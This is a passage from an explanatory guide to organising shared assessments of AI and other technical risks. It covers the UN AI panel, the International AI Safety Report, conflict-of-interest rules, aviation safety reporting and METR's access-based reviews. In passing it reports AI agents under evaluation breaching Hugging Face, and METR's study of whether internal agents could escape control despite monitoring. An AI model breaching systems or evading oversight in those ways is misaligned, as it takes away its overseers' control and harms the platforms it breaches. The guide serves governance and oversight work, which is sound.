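# Shared Assessments of High-Stakes Technical Risks: How to Set Them Up, Run Them and Get Them Used

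## What a shared assessment of risk is

A shared assessment of risk is an organised, published judgement of what the evidence shows about a possible harm, made for several decision-makers. The best-known are produced by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports inform negotiations under the United Nations climate convention. Other bodies do similar work on the ozone layer, substances that may cause cancer, the safety of nuclear plants and, since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these bodies gather scientists to weigh the published literature, some send reviewers to examine confidential company records, and some collect probabilities from forecasters.

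*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) defines an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form that decision-makers can use. An assessment is "formal" if an outsider can easily identify its products, its participants and the authority that issues the result. The knowledge is "selected" because assessments differ in coverage, and because some involve new research while others only evaluate what exists. The definition leaves open which kinds of expertise count as knowledge, and its decision-makers include companies, laboratories and civil society as well as governments. An assessment is shared when decision-makers with different interests can rely on the same text.

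Unlike private advice, a shared assessment is open for others to test and build on. A minister's scientific adviser may read the same papers as an expert panel and reach the same view, but the advice stays inside the ministry. Clark and colleagues left private advice out of their study because they suspected that very different factors determine its influence.

An audit is narrower than a shared assessment. An auditor examines a particular model or firm, often against a fixed standard, while an assessment body asks what anyone knows about a danger, wherever it arises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes audits as formal reviews of an AI model's performance and impacts, or of an organisation's compliance with standards, policies and procedures.

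An assessment, unlike a regulator's ruling, is not binding. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the United Nations' AI counterpart to the IPCC works under a similar restriction. A single study reports what one team found, while the members of an assessment body have to judge how far that finding holds given the studies that disagree with it.

A review by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models, is a borderline case. It covers one section of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's reviewers, who had seen non-public material, concluded in the original version of their review that the report did not adequately support this claim. The review is formal and public, and anyone deciding how far to trust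 Anthropic's claim can use it. But it judges only one company's argument. A government that wanted to know the size of the risk across the industry would need reviews of several developers on the same questions.

### The problem it answers

Scholars of international relations have long doubted that scientific information has much influence on governments. As Clark and colleagues summarise the argument, officials tend to believe that other governments publish information to manipulate them, and so see an international assessment as another tool of the powerful. This suspicion weakens when officials recognise that their country's welfare depends on what other countries do. It also weakens after shocks such as the discovery of the ozone hole, when officials often seek out experts with good connections abroad.

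Distrust between companies and governments is different because the companies hold most of the evidence. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first publication of a panel the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, describes this imbalance. Companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Rival developers have the same reason as governments to doubt the results.

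Few of these parties could check the evidence for themselves. Developing a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, so most researchers can't afford to replicate the work independently. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than those available to the public. According to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones). Pooling expertise is the obvious response, but the assessment will still be incomplete if the experts can't see the companies' evidence.

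Assessing risk is harder when a technology changes quickly and evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Bengio and colleagues call the choice this creates for policymakers an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The UN panel uses the same term to mean that policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but by the time it exists it might be too late to make them. Taken alone, the panel's wording leans towards early action because it mentions only the danger of delay, so the two definitions are not interchangeable.

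A shared assessment can shorten the argument over whose evidence to believe and show decision-makers how much evidence supports each concern, though it can do little to make evidence arrive sooner. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media, but note that the evidence for risks that may arise from future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. A minister can act on either kind of evidence, but should know which kind supports a given concern.

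There is some dispute about how much a shared assessment helps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who called shared scientific understanding a "precondition for progress" on climate change and biodiversity. That is a fairly modest claim, since governments can agree on the facts and still fail to act on them. The IPCC's record is consistent with it. The position paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) counts six IPCC assessment reports over 37 years, each closely tied to high-level international climate policy. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw the appeal of a similar structure for AI, but they also noted the IPCC's well-documented limitations as a governance mechanism.

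### Three forms

The oldest and most familiar form is a panel that reviews the literature. Its members read what others have published, weigh it and write a joint account. A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* this way, with comments from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. A panel can cover a wide field and involve many countries, but it has little to review when companies don't publish much.

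An assessor with access to private evidence can reach judgements that outsiders could not reach alone. Developers give it documents, models or staff time on agreed terms, and it publishes its conclusions. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Readers still have to trust a judgement whose evidence they cannot fully inspect, and the assessor depends on the continued cooperation of the companies it judges.

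On a forecasting platform, many people give probabilities for a question about the future, such as whether a specified event will happen by a specified date. The organisers combine the probabilities, and the outcome later shows whose forecasts were close. This method suits questions on which there is little or no published research, but it works badly for vague questions, because nobody can score a forecast without an agreed test of whether it came true. Decision-makers also learn little from a probability alone about why the forecasters chose it.

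| Body | Form | Since | Owner or sponsor | Product | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC Monographs programme | Panel | 1971 | World Health Organization's cancer agency | Classification of substances and exposures by cancer hazard | Health agencies, regulators |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Assessor | 1979 | US nuclear operators | Confidential plant evaluations | Operators' executives |
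| IPCC | Panel | 1988 | Member governments | Assessment reports with summaries for policymakers | Governments, climate negotiators |
| Scientific Assessment Panel of the Montreal Protocol | Panel | 1989 | Parties to the ozone treaty | Periodic ozone assessments | Treaty parties |
| Millennium Ecosystem Assessment | Panel | 2001 | UN Environment Programme (lead) | Ecosystem assessment, completed in 2005 | Governments, local decision-makers |
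| Metaculus | Platform | 2015 | Company of the same name | Pooled public forecasts | Researchers, policymakers, the public |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Platform | 2022 | Independent non-profit | Forecasts by experts and by generalists with top records | Policymakers, authors of other assessments |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Panel | 2023 | Summit governments; secretariat in the UK and Canada | Regular report on AI capabilities and risks | Policymakers |
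| METR | Assessor | 2023 | Independent non-profit | Model evaluations, reviews of developers' risk reports | Developers, governments |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Panel | 2025 | UN General Assembly | Regular assessments and thematic briefs | UN member states |

The cancer agency assesses hazard, the capacity of a substance to cause harm. Risk also includes how likely and how large the harm is, and readers who confuse the two will misread the agency's results. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations fits the definition of a shared assessment only loosely, because it does not publish its plant evaluations. It is still a useful comparison for AI because the companies it assesses set it up and paid for it. The UN panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. It is too new to have much of a record, and the United Nations (2026) expects its first comprehensive report in 2027.

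Bodies that assess risks also use one another's work. Bengio and colleagues added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development to their 2026 edition, so that policymakers could see a range of possible outcomes. Some related documents record agreement among researchers without assessing a risk in detail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, sets out where AI researchers agree on what to study, and is meant to help governments plan. A funder can use it directly, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model would need a more detailed assessment of the risk.

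### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

After a first round of case studies, Clark and colleagues proposed that users must see an assessment as salient, credible and legitimate. They were trying to explain why decision-makers take up some assessments and ignore others of similar scientific quality. They had expected the explanation to lie mostly in the content of the reports and in the ties between those who wrote them and those who used them, but they concluded that getting the science right was only part of it. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) gives the fullest definitions of the three terms.

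Salience is users' belief that an assessment bears on a decision they face. A farmer choosing a planting date needs to know when the rains will come, so a sound forecast of total rainfall may be of little use to him. Even a sound finding lacks salience if it arrives after the decision, or long before anyone has thought of making it.

Credibility is users' belief that an assessment is technically sound. Most users cannot test this, so they judge by who took part, which organisations backed the work, and whether the result seems to reflect science or interests. Their judgement can change later, as they see whether the scientists were right.

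Legitimacy is users' belief that the assessors worked fairly and took account of the people affected. It depends on who took part, whose concerns reached the agenda and how the assessors handled objections. Users may accept every number in a report and still reject it because of how it was produced.

The early IPCC had two of these qualities but lacked the third. Its subject was salient because climate change was already on the international agenda, and its founders gave priority to credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants. But participants from developing countries began to question the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. Their complaint was about who took part, so more peer review would not have answered it. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s failed in another way. Its intended audience, the parties to the Convention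 on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions the assessors had asked and largely ignored the result.

Both cases also show that these qualities depend on who is judging the report, because users apply their own standards. A government with many scientists on the early IPCC could find a report legitimate while a government with none did not find the same report legitimate. Cash and colleagues also observe that people more readily judge information salient, credible or legitimate when others already do. A sponsor who asks whether an assessment is credible therefore also needs to ask which users would find it credible. For AI, those users might include a frontier developer's safety team, its chief executive, a regulator, and a government with no AI industry of its own, and there is little reason to expect them all to agree.

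Measures that raise one quality can lower another. If decision-makers help to choose the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Keeping the scientists separate protects them from that suspicion, but makes them more likely to answer questions that decision-makers don't have. The workshop participants in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* faced the same difficulty when they considered an IPCC for AI. Such a body would need insulation from commercial and geopolitical pressure, but its legitimacy would come from broad participation. They judged this to be at least as much a problem of political design as a technical one. Bengio and colleagues tried to combine independence with broad participation. Their report's industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, while the independent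 writing team kept full discretion over the content. This arrangement may or may not satisfy sceptics of the industry.

The three terms are also used outside environmental policy. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, a study of how the design of such committees affects their advice, adopts the framework from Cash and colleagues with slightly different labels (quality, relevance and legitimacy). This suggests that the vocabulary is convenient, but it does not establish that the three qualities predict influence. Clark and colleagues set out to explore propositions and left the testing to later scholars.

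### The order of work

Clark and colleagues came to see an assessment as a social process, and the published report as only one visible sign of it. Much of what determines whether an assessment succeeds therefore happens before drafting begins. The sponsors have to decide who commissions, owns and writes the assessment, and then how its authors will get evidence that companies hold privately. The authors then grade that evidence and state how uncertain they are. Where data are scarce, they may also ask experts for probabilities or run a forecasting platform. Finally, they agree on a text and a way to keep it current.

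After a report is published, somebody has to get its findings into decisions inside an organisation, and some findings matter only if competing companies act on them together. AI developers have begun to build a record of how they respond to outside assessments, and a new body can study that record before it approaches them. The sponsors should also arrange early for someone to check whether the body works, because the check needs a record of what users believed and did before the first report came out.

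## Deciding who commissions, owns and writes the assessment

Before drafting begins, the sponsors of an assessment have to decide seven things: who commissions it, who pays for it, what it covers, whether it may recommend policies, who has final approval of the text, who writes it, and how to handle writers with a stake in the findings. The early choices constrain the later ones. For example, governments that commission a report usually expect some say over who writes it.

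The IPCC, the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN scientific panel on AI made these choices differently.

| Choice | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Member governments | UK government, after the 2023 Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Money | Voluntary contributions, mainly from governments | UK government support for the secretariat | Voluntary contributions from three governments and a private fund |
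| Scope | Climate science, impacts and responses | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Policy recommendations | No | No | No |
| Last word on the text | Scientists for the chapters; governments approve the summary | Chair and writers | The 40 members |
| Choice of authors | Governments and observer organisations nominate, the bureau selects | Chair leads a writing team; governments nominate advisers | Open call, Secretary-General's list, Assembly vote |
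| Industry employees | Eligible, subject to conflict rules | Comment on drafts | Eligible as full members |

### Commissioner and funder

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC, and its member governments now run it through a plenary in which each has a seat. According to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments help to define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. The plenary also makes the rules of procedure, which a smaller bureau administers. A government that has approved both the questions and the summary can't easily disown the findings. But an assessment cycle takes six or seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

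The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it. He and his team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. They could start quickly because no plenary had to agree on rules first. The drawback is that the report depends heavily on one host government's continued interest.

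The UN panel's mandate comes from resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August. The Assembly provided no new money. It asked the Secretary-General to find staff within existing resources, and it encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the private Omidyar Network Fund. None is an AI developer, although the resolution allows developers to contribute.

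Readers can learn little about funders' influence from a list of names. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the panel had published no amounts, no conditions and no split between cash and in-kind support. They said this was not evidence of capture. They want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can trace one government's money to one finding. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is hardly hostile to the idea. The website that carried the article has itself received Omidyar money, which suggests that funders with no connections are hard to find in this field.

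On 25 September 2026, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. This is one outlet's allegation, and the word "conflicts" in its headline could cover anything from a properly declared interest to a breach of the rules. Readers could judge it better if the panel had published the amounts and conditions of its funding in July. A new body can avoid this problem with little effort by publishing its funding agreements with its first report.

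### Scope and policy advice

The General Assembly asked its panel to cover all of AI except military uses. That exclusion probably made the resolution easier to adopt, but it leaves some of the gravest uses of AI unexamined. The panel's preliminary report covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights, and culture and child safety. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* covers only the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI.

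A broad scope gives more governments a reason to read the report. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members, China's representative asked them to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own expertise) as a "core issue", and a report confined to catastrophic risk would have offered little on that. But a broad scope also means the panel must choose what to emphasise. Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covered the harms of existing systems in less depth, and they noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members. The panel may have had good reasons for its ranking, but it had not published them. A short note on how it chose and ranked its topics would have answered much of this criticism.

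None of the three bodies recommends policies. The usual formula is that an assessment should be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". For example, it would be policy-relevant to report that a certain safeguard fails in one test out of five, but prescriptive to add that governments should ban models that rely on it. Leaving out such recommendations lets governments that want different policies use the same text.

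The UN panel's first months show that this line is hard to hold. On 21 September 2026 the panel released its first thematic brief, a short paper on an emerging issue. It covered a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), stopping the incident gave no assurance that humans could reliably control such agents. The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. That suggestion is still a finding of sorts, but it comes close to telling governments who should be responsible for the problem.

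UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the brief the same day. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that he also noted a call for governments to explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification. In October, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, joined about 400 scientists in an open letter asking for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

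The resolution does not bar panel members from campaigning. But a government that dislikes the proposal in the letter may now read the panel's next brief as an argument for it. The sponsors of a new body could ask its chairs not to campaign on questions it is assessing. They would lose some good candidates, since scientists who know a danger well often want to speak about it. The rule therefore makes more sense for the chairs, whom the public identifies with the report, than for ordinary members.

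### Ownership of the text

Whoever can change or block the wording owns the text. In the IPCC, scientists own the long chapters but share ownership of the summary with governments, which approve it line by line. In the *International AI Safety Report*, the chair and writers have full discretion, and a panel of nominated experts can only advise them. Governments have therefore publicly backed the project without endorsing its findings.

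The UN panel also owns its text. It had full discretion over the content of the preliminary report, which does not represent the views of the UN. Its members have the formal UN status of "experts on mission" and promise to take no instructions from governments or anyone else. Staff from the United Nations University help with drafting and answer to the panel on content.

Governments considered giving themselves more control. An early draft of the resolution, on which the business group ICC (2025) commented, had two committees, one of experts and one advisory. The Assembly would have divided the advisory committee's 40 seats equally among the UN's regional groups. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested going further to win political support, with an Advisory Council that could amend the report's wording by a two-thirds vote and would approve the final version. But such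 a council could vote down a scientific finding that its authors still believed, and the outvoted members would have good reason to reject the result. The IPCC's consensus rule is slower, but it spares governments from having a text imposed on them.

Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says the bloc wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The final resolution has no second committee. The Assembly can question the co-chairs up to twice a year, and the panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties.

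Governments did keep one strong form of control, because the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate. It can do so at a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that first called for the panel. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) puts that review in September 2027. Governments can't edit the panel's first comprehensive report, due the same year, but they can judge the panel by it. Members who want the panel to survive may feel pressure to avoid offending anyone, though there is no sign so far that they have given in to it.

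The Assembly also left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. Oweke attributes this to expediency, since governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The UK's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the result. The other co-chair, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, explained part of the panel's approach at the July launch, telling reporters that it had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

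It is unclear how many of the panel's 40 members must agree to form a consensus, or what happens to the views of the rest. The preliminary report carries a disclaimer that no member is expected to endorse every point, but Tucker and colleagues objected that readers can't see where the members disagreed. The panel describes documenting disagreement as part of its mandate. In its September press release, it said that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that its findings need no UN approval, but it gave no threshold for consensus or procedure for dissent.

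The secretariat also raises doubts. Oweke reports that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. The office now coordinates it anyway, with staff from other agencies taking part. Tucker and colleagues want a clear firewall between the scientific work and the office, which has its own policy aims. A secretariat that schedules the meetings and raises the money can influence a report even without a vote, so the published rules should list its duties.

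### Choosing the authors

Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates to be IPCC authors, and the bureau selects among them for expertise and regional balance. For the *International AI Safety Report*, governments nominated the advisers, but the chair leads a separate writing team.

The UN used an open competition to find members for its scientific panel on AI. Its *Open Call for Candidates* asked for an application form and a short CV, both in English, by 31 October 2025. There were more than 2,600 candidates, or about 65 for each seat, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN digital office that now coordinates the secretariat reviewed them. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, the Secretary-General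 proposed 40 names on 4 February 2026 for three-year terms that began on 12 February.

The Assembly had decided in advance that no more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, that UN staff could not apply, and that the list had to balance regions and genders. The 40 members come from 37 countries. But the posts are unpaid, which favours people whose employers, including large technology companies, will give them the time. The Assembly encouraged donors to pay for travel from developing countries, but this does not compensate members for their time.

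The panel's appointment went to a vote because the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote. The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Inquirer, she also complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

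Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose him without opposing the other 39 experts, and it abstained.

These objections call for different remedies. The UN could answer the complaint about transparency by publishing how the reviewers scored candidates and why the Secretary-General preferred some to others. Answering Ukraine's complaint would have required a way to challenge an individual candidate before the vote. No selection procedure would satisfy a government that thinks the UN should not assess AI at all. This last objection is more important than it looks from the lopsided vote. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, which gives those two governments the most control over the technology,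 and one of them rejected the panel at the start.

### Conflicts of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when money, employment or loyalty could affect their judgement on the subject being assessed. The General Assembly required all candidates for the UN panel to disclose any such conflicts in full, but did not disqualify anyone for having them. Members must keep their disclosures up to date.

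As a result, the United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists people who work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Oweke counts four members in this group, all with primary positions at large American technology companies, and doubts whether the panel can keep the industry's influence out. The page also lists a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank and a co-founder of the software company Multiverse Computing. It lists no current employees of OpenAI or Anthropic.

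The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has stricter rules. The scientists who vote on a classification must have no relevant conflicts of interest. Company representatives can attend only as observers, and they neither draft the text nor vote. The agency sometimes invites a specialist with a conflict because it needs their knowledge, but that person also takes no part in the evaluation.

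The cancer agency loses relatively little knowledge by excluding company scientists, because it relies on publicly available studies that an independent toxicologist can read just as well. The choice is harder for AI, because people who work on developers' unreleased systems know which tests are easy to fool and which published results are already out of date. An assessment without them may be independent but wrong. However, an employee bound by confidentiality can't share the company's evidence with the panel. A DeepMind researcher mostly gives the panel background knowledge and a sense of which claims are implausible, and the panel could get much of that by asking such people to comment on drafts.

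The drawback of including industry members is that readers discount what they say, even when it is sensible. At the panel's September event in New York, Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive and panel member, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reported similar remarks from both co-chairs, including Bengio, who asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. Although Barral and Bengio said much the same thing, a suspicious reader could take his remark as scientific caution and hers as a company defending its business.

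Keeping industry out does not guarantee trust either. The cancer agency still had a long fight with industry over its finding on the weedkiller glyphosate, despite its exclusions. In AI, keeping industry out would not remove the influence of its money, because companies fund a great deal of academic research. A professor whose laboratory depends on a developer's grants may be less independent of that developer than a former employee with no shares.

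The *International AI Safety Report* lies between these two models because it has industry reviewers but independent writers. This arrangement draws on most of the industry's knowledge without giving industry a vote. It works best if the writers publish the reviewers' comments with their replies, so that outsiders can see which objections changed the text.

The right rule for industry experts also depends on the question being assessed. The ozone treaty's technology panel included industry engineers because they knew which substitute chemicals worked. A body that assesses whether a safeguard is feasible needs similar people among its members. If it assesses how dangerous a company's product is, that company's employees should advise and leave the judgement to others.

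Every body that admits people with interests also has to decide who sees their declarations. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency publishes individual forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. The UN panel's preliminary report contained no individual declarations. Tucker and colleagues recommend full publication and a committee that can remove a member from a discussion. The committee seems to me more important in principle, but publication is quicker to arrange and would let outsiders check the committee's work.

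### The argument over an "IPCC for AI"

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and several co-authors called for an independent body of experts, modelled on the IPCC, to tell governments what AI systems can do and what is likely to come next. The case for a shared account of the facts is good, but the IPCC's structure suits AI less well. A finding about AI models may be out of date within months, whereas a finding about warming is still useful after a six-year cycle. Much of the evidence about AI also belongs to companies, including some that Suleyman and his co-authors had led, while climate scientists publish most of theirs.

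The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, called the idea a mistake. Sceptics of regulation have some reason to worry that a single official panel could turn provisional findings into orthodoxy, which officials could then cite to justify rules they already wanted. In September 2026, the UN panel's first brief and the call for a new international institution reached governments on the same day, which lends this worry some support. But officials who lack a shared assessment still regulate, relying on whichever experts they happen to know. The worry is a better argument for publishing dissent and having more than one assessment body than for having none.

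In the position paper mentioned earlier, Rishi Bommasani and his co-authors propose that researchers, instead of governments, build scientific consensus on AI policy through NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. This would not need a treaty or a UN vote, and because the people who understand the systems follow the conference, its findings could be highly credible to other researchers. Legitimacy would be harder to win, because no government chose the participants, companies sponsor the conference, and many of the researchers who publish there work for developers. Its expertise is also narrow for questions about employment or human rights. It could be a good place to settle whether a test measures what its designers claim, and other bodies could then cite the answer.

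In 2024, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for two bodies, a broad, political one backed by the UN and a fast, technical one. Governments now have roughly this arrangement in the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report*. The difference in speed has been smaller than the argument implied. The UN panel first met in March 2026, published its preliminary report about three months later and had issued a brief on the Hugging Face breach by September. It could move quickly because governments do not approve its text, though Oweke cautions that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

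Two bodies are most useful when each can catch the other's mistakes. Bengio chairs one of these and co-chairs the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence for a government than agreement between two separately led groups. The overlap may save duplicated work, and few scientists have his standing with both researchers and governments. The sponsors could give the two reports different chairs without losing much when the UN panel's members finish their terms in February 2029, or sooner if either body changes its leadership.

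## Getting evidence that companies hold privately

Even a panel with a sound mandate and independent authors can review only what companies publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Reviewing the published literature more carefully can't recover this missing information.

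In November 2026, METR compared a public risk report by Anthropic with the private version and other internal data. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the public report understated how much the company's AI development had sped up. A panel relying on the public report would have unknowingly repeated the understatement.

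Some of the reasons for secrecy are better than others. A memo showing that staff knew of a hazard can become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers discourage circulating it. The first company to disclose its near misses may look more dangerous than rivals that keep quiet. That matters a good deal to a company about to go public, as Anthropic was that November. Competition is a stronger reason in AI than in most industries, because the facts that show how risky a model is can also show rivals how to build one.

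Security is the reason for secrecy that outsiders find easiest to accept. A detailed account of a safeguard helps people who want to defeat it, and every outside organisation that holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. In a security update, METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes nothing sensitive was obtained, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Its protections were already fairly elaborate. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may know about work on an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename (METR, 2026).

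Confidentiality of this kind addresses companies' worries about competition and security. It helps much less with liability, because an assessor can't promise that a regulator or a court won't take action against the company, a problem that aviation had to solve first.

### How aviation learned from its near misses

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet approaching Washington flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly cleared the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

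The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which has no power over them, collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. Reporters put their name and contact details on a separate strip. Analysts read the report, sometimes telephone the reporter to clarify it, then date-stamp the strip and return it. They remove names from the record and generalise or delete other details that could identify anyone. NASA puts many of the reports in a public database and alerts the FAA to urgent hazards.

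The FAA's rules forbid it to use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the reporter had no violations in the previous five years, and the date stamp shows that the report went to NASA within ten days. The FAA gives up some penalties in exchange for hearing about errors, most of which it would never have detected otherwise.

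NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received about two million since 1976. The reports can reveal that a hazard exists, but they are poor evidence of how common it is because people choose whether to report. A rise in reports about one airport may mean that it has become more dangerous or that its pilots have become more conscientious about reporting.

Measuring how often a problem occurs requires records that don't depend on someone deciding to file a report. In 2007, the FAA started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which combines data that aircraft record automatically with the voluntary reports airline staff make to their employers. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds and analyses the data. The more than 40 participating airlines operate nearly all American commercial flights. Each airline can compare itself with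 the industry but can't see a rival's results. A board of government and industry members controls what analysts may study, and the participants agreed not to use the data for punishment.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group, uses these findings to choose safety measures and check whether they work. It reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The fall was real, but data pooling can't explain much of it, because ASIAS began only a year before the period ended and the team's early work relied mainly on investigations of past accidents. Airlines were also fitting better systems to warn pilots of terrain and other aircraft, and flying became safer in many countries that had no comparable programme. Fatal airline crashes are also so rare that one more or one fewer can change the figure noticeably.

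Pooled data are also useless until someone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then found more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 on which helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there. The records existed before the crash, but nobody with the power to move the helicopter route had acted on them.

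A similar scheme for AI would be harder to run. An average across more than 40 airlines hides each member fairly well, but with four or five frontier developers, a knowledgeable reader can often guess which company an anonymous incident came from. Aircraft also record the same quantities in much the same way, whereas AI evaluations still lack common technical standards. A private assessor also can't waive a fine. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create "safe harbors", legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing, with limits that stop companies from using them to escape liability for harm. This protection would probably work best for individual employees who report near misses, as it did for pilots.

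### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In AI, the closest thing to a pooled assessment so far is a pilot by METR. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out the plan, which was to assess each developer as an organisation, without concentrating on one model, and to combine the results into a public judgement on the whole industry. The first attempt, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It asked whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could escape control while working inside those companies. The process had five steps:

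1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw "chain of thought", the unedited text in which a model works through a problem.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly progress was going.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
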